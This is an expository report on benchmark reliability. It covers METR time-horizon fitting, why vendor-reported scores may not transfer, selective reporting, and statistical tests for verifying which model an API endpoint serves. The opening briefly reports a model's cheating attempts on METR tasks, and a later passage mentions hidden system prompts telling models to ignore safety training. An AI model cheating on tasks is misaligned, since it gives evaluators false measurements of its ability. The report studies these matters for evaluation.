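If cheating attempts are counted as failures, the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a high horizon, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

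METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another harness might have produced different horizons under the same rule. The standard method is still the most reasonable for comparing Sol with METR's earlier results, provided readers treat 11.3 hours as a cautious estimate.

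METR had changed its published horizons a few months earlier without testing any model again. It calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software mistakenly included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR has few tasks longer than the strongest models' horizons, so shorter tasks largely determine where their curves lie, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

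The corrected method can still lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. As an experiment, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them it dropped more steeply. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

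METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated log of these updates. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, before the correction, and GPT-5.4 on 10 April, after it. Anyone who compared the two horizons as first published would have mistaken part of the correction for a difference between the models.

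## Why vendor-reported scores often fail to transfer

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the first scores itself. Many readers take these *vendor-reported scores* as a forecast of how the model will perform for them. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. The vendor measured the score under one configuration.
2. The reader will use the model under another.
3. Such differences can move a score by as much as the gaps between competing models.
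4. The vendor's report omits what a reader would need to correct for them.

If all four hold, the score does not predict the reader's result without further testing. Even an accurate score can fail to transfer, so a failure does not imply that the vendor was dishonest.

Vendors largely concede that their test conditions differ from their customers'. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI notes that each score is the highest at any reasoning effort. It ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, and warns that production ChatGPT may give "slightly different output" because the system prompts and tools there differ. The dispute is therefore about whether the differences are large and whether readers can correct for them.

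### Eight published scores that held up

Epoch AI has the best evidence that the differences are small. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, and compared the published score with its own. The last column below shows how many points apart the two scores had to be to count as significantly different.

| Model | Published (%) | Epoch AI (%) | Difference | Needed for significance |
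|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences was significant, and the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare and found no sign that vendors had raised their scores by majority voting. Even Llama 4 Maverick did reasonably well, although its LMArena ranking came from a special chat version.

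Mistral had not published a GPQA-Diamond score, so its row uses a third-party result it endorsed. Without that row, the average excess rises to 1.1 points, and six of the seven vendors' scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 12.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a small upward bias.

Epoch AI's test could not have detected a small bias in any single score. A true gap as large as the figure in the last column would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the gap would have to be about 5.6 points for Grok 4 and 9 points for DeepSeek R1. By September 2026, all six models in OpenAI's launch table scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a range of only 3.4 points, so an error too small for the test to detect could reverse their ranking.

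Pairing the individual answers would detect smaller gaps, but Epoch AI had only averages from the vendors. Epoch AI also treated those averages as exact, which slightly increases the test's false positive rate.

Configuration also has few ways to affect a GPQA-Diamond score. The model reads one question and answers with one letter, without tools or a long history to manage. Changing the prompt and temperature made no clear difference to gpt-oss on this benchmark, though a bad endpoint can still ruin the result, as it did for GLM-4.6. The eight comparisons show that two careful testers can get similar scores on a simple test, but a customer of a faulty provider may still get a different score, and results on an agent benchmark may be further apart.

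### The same models in three launch tables

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first days of September 2026. Their launch tables also included older models, so readers can compare the scores different companies reported for the same model on the same benchmark. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and OpenAI's announcement both give results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For Anthropic's table, this report takes the AutomationBench figures below from the blog of Vellum, an AI software company, and the OSWorld figure from Marie's (2026) newsletter article about the four releases, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*.

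| Benchmark | Model | OpenAI's table | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | 19.6 | 46.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7 | – | 62.7 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | – | 74.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7 | – | 73.0 |

On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Meta's figures are more than 20 points higher than the other companies'. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% in Meta's table and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's, so a reader who combined the two tables would put Muse Spark 8 points ahead. That reader would also put the older GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Astra, because Sol scored 46.7% in Meta's table, but OpenAI's own table has Astra 23 points ahead of Sol. The two tables evidently use different scales. Marie suspects differences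 in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, but can't tell which is responsible.

Opus 5 beat Sol on AutomationBench in all three tables, but its lead was 8.8 points in OpenAI's and only 3.6 in Meta's. A reader could reasonably have predicted which of the two would do better in another company's test, but not either model's score.

The companies' tables agree closely on DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, but that may be because they copied the same runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. According to Marie, both Google and Meta took their rivals' scores from there. OpenAI's figures are so similar that they may have come from there too.

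Google's score for Gemini 3.8 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working through a command line, may be higher than an outside tester's. According to a review by IntuitionLabs, Google reported between 89.4% and 90.8%, while Vals AI got 81.3%. The review took the Vals AI result second-hand from a benchmark tracker and doesn't explain the gap. If the figures are right, the gap is 8.1 to 9.5 points. By comparison, the best models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are within 2.1 points of one another on this benchmark in Meta's table.

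The launch tables, the scaffold effects on SWE-bench Verified and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that configuration matters as much as the choice of model on agent benchmarks. Epoch AI's result suggests that configuration usually changes scores by no more than a few points on simple question-and-answer tests run through a reliable endpoint.

### Missing settings in 101,955 results

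Readers can correct for the differences only if evaluators publish enough detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, using the public record as of 4 June 2026. The results came from harness logs, leaderboards and direct contributions, and covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

The record for each combination was checked for the temperature and maximum reply length. Records for agent benchmarks were also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work. At least one of these fields was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the evaluation plan or the limits.

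Vendors' entries in the record were less complete than third parties'. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, vendors' entries filled in an average of 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for third parties'.

Some vendors do disclose their settings, despite the zero in the audit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* gives the exact model identifier and states that the company used default sampling, high reasoning effort and a single attempt per question. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, from spring 2026, lists the processor cores and memory that each Terminal-Bench task received. But companies often publish these details separately from the scores. For example, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) sends readers to another page for the methodology. A database built from logs and leaderboards can easily miss such pages,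 and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is incomplete. Their audit is therefore better evidence of what reaches the shared record than of everything vendors disclose.

Outside evaluators can also report settings incompletely. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the provider, the reasoning effort, a limit of 128,000 output tokens and error margins for most scores, but gives the temperature only as "Default". Anyone repeating the test later has to find out what the default was at the time.

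Some disclosures let readers correct a score, at least roughly. Meta repaired the tests for five of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which could have raised the score by at most one percentage point. For most settings, readers can't calculate a maximum effect so easily. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a new test of recent browser vulnerabilities and explains in a footnote that the benchmark's 300-turn limit held the model back. Readers could not have worked out the size of that effect from the limit alone. When OpenAI ran Sol at similar settings with fewer limits, the score rose to 11.5%.

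Vendors disclose some useful information about their tests, but readers usually can't find the settings next to the score. A full list of settings would let readers repeat a test, but they could seldom use it to calculate what the score would be under different settings.

### Why the audit found more disagreement than Epoch AI

Reuel and colleagues also found 181 groups of scores in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a percentage scale.

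None of the eight differences in Epoch AI's comparison exceeded five points. If Epoch AI had drawn eight cases at random from a population in which 51.9% differed by more than five points, it would have had a 0.3% chance of finding no difference that large. The two studies must have sampled different kinds of cases, measured disagreement differently, or both.

One reason is that chance alone can push two scores past the five-point threshold. If repeated runs of one test have a standard deviation of 2 points, two honest testers' scores will differ by more than five points about 8% of the time. On a 30-question test, two extra correct answers raise the score by more than five points. Chance could explain some of the disagreements, especially on short benchmarks, but probably not disagreement in half of all groups.

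Name matching may have created other apparent conflicts. The audit's software had to recognise when differently written names meant the same model or benchmark. In a check of 200 samples of each, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If it mistook two benchmarks for one, their scores would appear to conflict. The paper's most dramatic example is Llama 3.2, for which Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of quite different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

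The audit also covered much more varied tests. Epoch AI compared a vendor's score on one benchmark with results from Epoch's own controlled runs, while the audit's groups include results from any two organisations. For instance, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis.

On MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, the audit's results are much closer to those of Epoch AI's comparison. Two or more organisations had reported scores for 166 models, but only six entries differed by more than the threshold. Some of the agreement may come from organisations copying one another's figures. Still, it fits the view that scores for well-known models usually agree on simple tests, while scores from the wider public record are much less safe to compare.

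Only about 900 of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs (1.8%) had more than one reporter, so the 51.9% figure is not the share of all published scores that are unreliable. Scores differed by more than the threshold in 7.2% of those 900 pairs. This is much lower than 51.9%, probably because most of the pairs had no matching metric on which to compare the scores.

For the other 98.2% of pairs, readers have no second result to check against. A vendor was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. So outside checks are missing most often on agent benchmarks, where the configuration matters most. Outsiders sometimes try to run a test but can't complete it, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes for Claude Fable 5.

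### Reporting the best of several runs

A vendor can also publish a score that its own configuration would not usually repeat. Suppose that a company runs a benchmark $k$ times and reports only the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected result is

$$E[\max(S_1,\ldots,S_k)] = \mu + m_k\sigma$$

where $m_k$ depends only on the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gains are:

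| Number of runs | $m_k$ | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |

A company that reports the best of five runs gains 2.3 points without improving the model. Another tester using the same settings will probably get a lower score, even though the company did get the score it reported.

Epoch AI's comparison can't rule out selection of this size. The seven vendors' average excess of 1.1 points is what they would have gained by reporting the better of two runs. But the excess has a rough 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.1 points, which is consistent with both no selection and reporting the best of five runs.

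Choosing the best setting has a similar effect when the settings perform about equally well. OpenAI took Astra's headline score on ARC-AGI-3 from the "high" setting, so a customer who chose "max" hoping for the best result would have used a setting that did slightly worse on that run.

Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck on a reported score. Meta averaged four runs on GPQA-Diamond and 15 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified for its Muse Spark models. Google DeepMind also averages several trials on smaller benchmarks. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average of four has a standard deviation of 1 point, and an average of 15 has about half a point. Averaging makes the score a more reliable measure of the model's performance in the vendor's configuration, but it doesn't make that configuration more like the reader's.

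### Choosing the benchmarks

Choosing which benchmarks to report can make a model look better even when each score is accurate. Two equally good models might score differently on 20 benchmarks, by chance or speciality, with differences that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points. If one company reports only the five benchmarks where its model does best against the other, its model will appear to lead by about 3.6 points on average.

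*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 benchmarks highlighted in the 2025 launch announcements of 139 models from 11 developers. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. GPQA-Diamond was one of the few widely used benchmarks, so it is convenient for a comparison like Epoch AI's but unrepresentative of the benchmarks in launch tables.

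The figures don't prove that companies choose benchmarks to hide weaknesses. Developers need new benchmarks when models approach 100% on the old ones, and an image model needs different tests from a coding model. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, where a company may report less flattering results. Whatever the reason, readers often can't find a rival's score on the benchmark a company highlights.

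Some vendors publish results that favour their competitors, which is evidence against the idea that companies show only the tests they win. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, OpenAI reports 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Meta reports that Muse Spark 1.3 came behind both Sol and Opus 5 on Meta's internal test of instruction following. However, outsiders can't repeat an internal benchmark, so they can't confirm or refute its results.

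### Tables that mix tests by different companies

Vendors' launch tables usually combine their own runs with scores published by rivals or independent evaluators, so a table is rarely a single experiment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), for example, explains that Google computed every model's score on a long-context test itself but took the ARC-AGI-2 results from ARC Prize. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, most scores for other companies' models come from those companies. Google ran the rival models only where it could find no published or official leaderboard result, as on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

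Marie sees nothing improper in reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test is the same. His objection is that a company may give its new model the latest harness and the highest effort while representing its rivals with older or less carefully tuned runs. The footnotes to OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra show how much can differ within a single table:

- On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI used the official settings for the Claude models and not the modified tasks and grading from Anthropic's system card.
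- On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it used Claude scores that include three of Anthropic's modifications.
- On FrontierCode, Astra received extra instructions, similar to those in OpenAI's coding tool, about writing clean code and avoiding unnecessary files.
- On ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, Astra and Sol ran without the usual six-hour limit.
- On two benchmarks, including ExploitGym, the scores under the name "Fable" come from Mythos.

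Whether Astra or Opus 5 scores higher on OSWorld 2.0 depends on the settings used. Astra's partial score was 72.6%, while Opus 5 scored 70.2% under the official settings and 75.4% in Anthropic's table. OpenAI was right to prefer the official settings for a comparison, provided that it also used them for Astra. A reader who ignored the footnote and took each model's score from its own developer would conclude that Opus 5 did better.

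The Mythos scores pose a different problem because Mythos lacks Fable's additional safeguards. They are evidence about the model that the two share, but a Fable customer who asked for a working exploit would probably trigger the safeguards. Safeguards can also distort a comparison between two versions. On AutomationBench, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%, but Vellum notes that Fable 5 received a zero wherever its safeguards intervened. Some of the apparent improvement may come from fewer interventions.

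Not every exception favours the company that made the table. OpenAI gave only Astra the extra instructions on FrontierCode, and Astra still finished slightly behind Fable 5. OpenAI says the six-hour limit makes little difference to its models because they work quickly. For the rivals in its Muse Spark table, Meta generally used the higher of the developer's own score and Meta's reproduction. According to the developer blog Tenten, Meta kept a similar policy for version 1.3, which could explain why its AutomationBench figures for Opus 5 and Sol are so high. The policy makes rivals harder to beat, but their scores may be the better of two results and so are no easier to transfer than the vendor's own.

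### What a vendor's best score can show

An outside tester can get a lower score than the vendor even if the vendor didn't exaggerate. Getting the best performance out of a model, which evaluators call *elicitation*, takes knowledge that the developer usually has first. Meta ran into this problem when it tested rival models on ScreenSpot-Pro, where models have to point to parts of a computer screen. Gemini gives the vertical coordinate before the horizontal one, so Meta had to read its answers in that order. Meta suspected that Grok 4.2 used yet another coordinate system and left its result out of the table. A tester who overlooked these differences would have marked accurate answers as wrong.

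Meta also warns that its tools and system prompts may not get the best performance from other companies' agents. Vendors can reasonably raise the same concern about independent evaluators who run every model in one standard scaffold. When a vendor reports a higher score than an independent evaluator, the vendor's score may better reflect what the model can do.

That defence supports a claim about what is possible. In the earlier notation, where $c$ is the access configuration and $h$ the harness, the vendor has shown that

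$$f(a,c,h,d,r) \geq s \quad\text{for at least one choice of } c \text{ and } h$$

Apart from chance, one honest set of runs is enough to establish this for the benchmark. A reader who wants a forecast needs a different claim, about the particular configuration $c'$ and harness $h'$ that they will use:

$$f(a,c',h',d,r) = s \pm e$$

where $e$ is the stated error. More runs under the vendor's configuration would measure $s$ more precisely, but they would not show how much the score changes when $c$ becomes $c'$.

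A high score obtained under special conditions can be useful for some purposes. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should care about its best performance, so removing the time limit on ExploitGym makes sense. But for someone who will use the model's first answer on tasks like those in SRE-Bench, the 88.0% that OpenAI gives Astra for a single attempt is a better starting point than the 99.2% within four attempts.

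A model can score higher in outside testing than its vendor reports. Meta reports a binary score of 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3 on OSWorld 2.0, but the leaderboard run by Snorkel AI lists it at 39.25%. The two tests may have used different tasks or settings. A buyer who marked Meta's score down, assuming that vendors always inflate their figures, would have moved further from the outside result.

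## Checking which model an endpoint serves

The model name in an endpoint's reply doesn't prove which model answered, so an outsider has only the text to go on, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that four, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, returned no probabilities.

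Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much. When Cai and colleagues tried this with open models, the replies named the family and the developer but gave the correct size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the answer with a system prompt such as "You are LLaMA".

### Why a benchmark score is weak evidence of identity

Two different models can get nearly the same score. Cai and colleagues compared open models with copies whose weights they had rounded to 8 bits. Qwen2-72B scored 82.2% on MMLU at full precision and 82.0% after rounding, and about 86.8% on GSM8K in both cases. A host could swap one version for the other and still pass a check based on either benchmark. But rounding Llama 3 8B lowered its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 20.4% to 15.2%.

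A different score doesn't prove that the endpoint serves a different model. A faulty template or failed requests can lower the score even when the endpoint serves the correct weights, as the comparison of GLM-4.6 providers showed. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can also blame a low score on that setting.

Even at temperature 0, comparing an endpoint's replies word for word with those from a trusted copy is unreliable. Cai and colleagues tried this for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with 100 prompts, and the replies from commercial endpoints never matched their own exactly. Small rounding differences between servers can cause this, so a tester who required exact matches would accuse honest providers. Token probabilities are a stronger signal where available, but they also shift slightly with the software and the type of GPU. The tester therefore has to test whether the endpoint's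 replies differ from the trusted copy's by more than chance would explain.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a *two-sample test*, a statistical check of whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. Their main version works like this:

1. The tester chooses 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asks for a continuation of each.
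2. The tester collects about ten continuations per passage from a trusted copy of the weights and ten from the endpoint, at the same temperature.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same passage, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The program combines the average counts into a distance between the two sets.

With $P$ for the trusted copy, $Q$ for the endpoint and $\bar{k}$ for the average number of matching positions, the distance is

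$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose two continuations from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the endpoint match at 14, and one from the trusted copy and one from the endpoint match at 9. The distance is $12 + 14 - 2 \times 9 = 8$. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0.

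To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the tester can pool the two sets of replies, split them randomly into two new groups and recalculate the distance. If only 10 of 1,000 such shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, chance would produce that result about 1% of the time, and the tester can conclude that the endpoint's replies differ from the trusted copy's.

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against rounded weights and hidden watermarks, with an average of ten replies per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate. It nearly always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time. Cai and colleagues later found that power against 8-bit rounding was below 20% for smaller models, even when the rounded version wrote every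 reply.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights in at least half the repeats. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Three of the 11 passed on the Wikipedia passages and failed only on programming problems or general instructions, so the result can depend on the choice of prompts.

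The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's replies to the same prompt were unusually similar to one another, which a different sampling setting could explain, so the difference doesn't mean that Perplexity had swapped the model.

Together passed every test, although it disclosed that it used rounded weights. Liang and his co-authors disclose that he co-founded Together and state that they did not share the results with any provider before publication. They also released their code and data, so others can check the result.

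### One reply per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual, so a dishonest provider might notice it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint and uses real messages that people sent to ChatGPT as prompts. The tester sends 100 prompts to the endpoint and generates 100 replies to each on a trusted copy of the model.

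The trusted copy then scores every reply by how unusual its words are. At each position, it lists all possible tokens from most to least probable and finds the place of the reply's token in that list. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so a reply that always uses the most probable token scores 0. Next, the test ranks the endpoint's reply among the 100 trusted replies to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 73 of them and ties with none, its rank is 0.73.

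If both models are the same, every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so about ten of the 100 prompts should fall into each tenth of the range. If 25 fall into the top tenth, the endpoint uses improbable tokens too often. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the overall departure from an even spread. If $n$ ranks were perfectly evenly spaced, the $i$-th smallest would be $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$. With $r_i$ for the $i$-th smallest rank that the tester actually gets, the statistic is

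$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

If the value is too large for chance to explain, the tester concludes that the models differ.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues compared their test with Gao's, giving each test 100 calls to the endpoint. They varied the share of replies that came from a rounded model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. A test that could not distinguish the rounded model from the original and had a 5% false alarm rate would score 0.05.

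| Model and rounding | Rank test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test was better at detecting 4-bit rounding, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit rounding. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, and the rank test scored 0.86 to 0.90 on them.

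On commercial endpoints, the rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged Gemma at Nebius in only 31%, below the researchers' 50% threshold for a significant deviation. A trivial difference can cause a false alarm, as it did for Mistral on Hugging Face's service. Gao's test flagged that endpoint in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service had left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position and made Gao's count of matching characters unreliable. After the researchers restored the space, Gao's test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

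### When only some requests go to another model

A gateway that sends every request to a cheaper model is easier to catch than one that diverts only a few. If it diverts 5% of requests at random, the chance that 60 independent queries include at least one diverted request is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. But the tester still has to recognise the other model's reply. If only half of that model's replies look unusual, the chance of seeing at least one of those falls to $1 - 0.975^{60}$, or about 78%.

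The correct model also gives unusual replies occasionally. If it does so 2% of the time, 60 queries to an honest provider will produce at least one unusual reply about 70% of the time. A single unusual reply is therefore weak evidence, and the tester has to check whether such replies occur more often than they would with the correct model.

IRIS, a method Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, checks which model an endpoint serves by requesting random digits, numbers or coin tosses. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. The tester collects replies from the correct model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to distinguish them. A reply counts as a "tell" if the classifier rates it as unusual enough for the correct model.

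Let $\alpha$ be the share of tells among the correct model's replies, $q$ the share among the substitute's and $f$ the share that the tester observes. The estimated share of diverted requests is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}$$

For example, if the correct model gives tells 5% of the time, the substitute 55% and the endpoint 20%, the estimate is $(20 - 5)/(55 - 5)$, or 30%. If the tester has no samples from the substitute, $q$ is unknown, but setting it to 100% gives a lower limit of about 16% here.

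Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS by mixing real replies from 17 models in known proportions. The table gives two quite different pictures of how many queries it needs:

| Share of replies from the substitute | Queries needed to rank mixed above honest batches | Detection rate of the 80-query test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 64 | 11% |
| 10% | About 32 | 30% |
| 20% | About 16 | 67% |
| 30% | – | 85% |
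| 40% | About 8 | – |
| 50% | – | 96% |

For a typical pair of models, the middle column gives the number of queries at which a mixed batch of replies looks more suspicious than an honest batch 95% of the time. The last column is more realistic because a real auditor has only one batch and must decide whether to accuse the provider. The number of queries needed for the last column's test grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, so detecting a 5% share as reliably as a 30% share would take about 36 times as many queries, or nearly 2,900.

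Even these detection rates cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to test. Most of the others involved closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models, or a claimed model whose replies had no distinctive patterns. The false alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but it was 56% for one pair. Before accusing a provider, an evaluator should therefore measure the false alarm rate for the claimed model, which can take thousands of replies from a trusted copy.

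IRIS also assumes that the gateway diverts each request independently, so it could miss an A/B test that assigns whole accounts to one model.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of providers serving the same open model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 cases. They attribute this to rounding and differences in low-level software. If nearly all providers differ measurably, detecting a difference is weak evidence of fraud, and the tester still needs to know whether the difference affects the results.

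### Seven routes to DeepSeek V4 Flash

In *Ventor-QTest* (August 2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash through the developer's official endpoint and six other providers, using two measures of deviation. To measure the average deviation, they sent each of 12 prompts 50 times, asking for a random choice among a few digits. They then compared each digit's frequency with its probability from DeepSeek's endpoint. These 600 one-token requests cost about a third of a cent per provider.

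The second measure detects occasional large deviations. Each provider generated 20 sequences of 500 tokens, and DeepSeek's endpoint calculated how surprising each token was. The table gives the 95th percentile of the deviations across the 20 sequences, along with results on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Provider | Average deviation | Extreme deviation | Terminal-Bench tasks passed (%) |
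|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.001 | 0.025 | 53.9 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.022 | 50.6 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.048 | 58.4 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.017 | 42.7 |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 0.026 | 59.6 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.054 | 37.1 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.020 | 51.7 |

All six outside providers differed significantly from the official endpoint on the digit test. But the seven endpoints' GPQA-Diamond scores ranged only from 69.7% to 74.7%, with overlapping 95% intervals. The average deviation did not predict Terminal-Bench results either (correlation of 0.08). Aliyun had by far the largest average deviation but passed nearly as many tasks as the official endpoint, while DigitalOcean had one of the smallest and passed the fewest.

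DigitalOcean's problems were on the longer tasks. Wu and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many model requests they typically needed and compared DigitalOcean with the average of five other routes:

| Task length | DigitalOcean (%) | Five other routes (%) | DigitalOcean timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 23 tasks | 82.6 | 76.5 | 4 |
| Next 22 | 31.8 | 62.7 | 10 |
| Next 22 | 18.2 | 37.3 | 16 |
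| Longest 22 | 13.6 | 28.2 | 17 |

DigitalOcean also had the largest extreme deviation, so Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional bad replies may do more harm in long tasks, which give them more chances to occur. A slow server is at least as plausible an explanation, because 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failed tasks timed out, and timeouts are more likely on long tasks even if every reply is good. StreamLake is a counterexample to the bad-reply explanation, because its extreme deviation was nearly as large but it passed more tasks than the official endpoint. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the deviation tests and the benchmark at different times and cannot establish the cause.

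Detecting a difference and showing that it matters require separate tests. With enough samples, a two-sample test will detect even a harmless difference, such as a slight preference for different synonyms. To show that a benchmark score still applies to another endpoint, the evaluator has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, then run the same tasks on both endpoints. If the limit is two points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference should lie between −2 and 2. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a large gap.

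Gao and colleagues also found only a moderate link between their distance measure and accuracy. On HumanEval's programming problems, the distance explained 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. Some pairs of endpoints had a large distance even though both solved almost no problems, because incorrect programs can differ in many ways.

### Closed models and providers that recognise a test

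The rank test needs the weights, so it works only for open models. For a closed model, the tester can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), in which 46% of unofficial resellers' endpoints failed an identity check, applied Gao's test this way. At one reseller, the replies from both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from those on the official endpoint. The paper warns that passing the test would not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

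This method can't check the developer's own endpoint. If OpenAI changed the model behind its endpoint, the reference would change too. Gao and colleagues suggest also using their test to compare replies saved on the day of the benchmark with later ones. A significant difference would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights, the system prompt or the server software. No outside test of this kind can show that the public model is the one the developer used for its launch scores, unless the developer also releases samples from that model.

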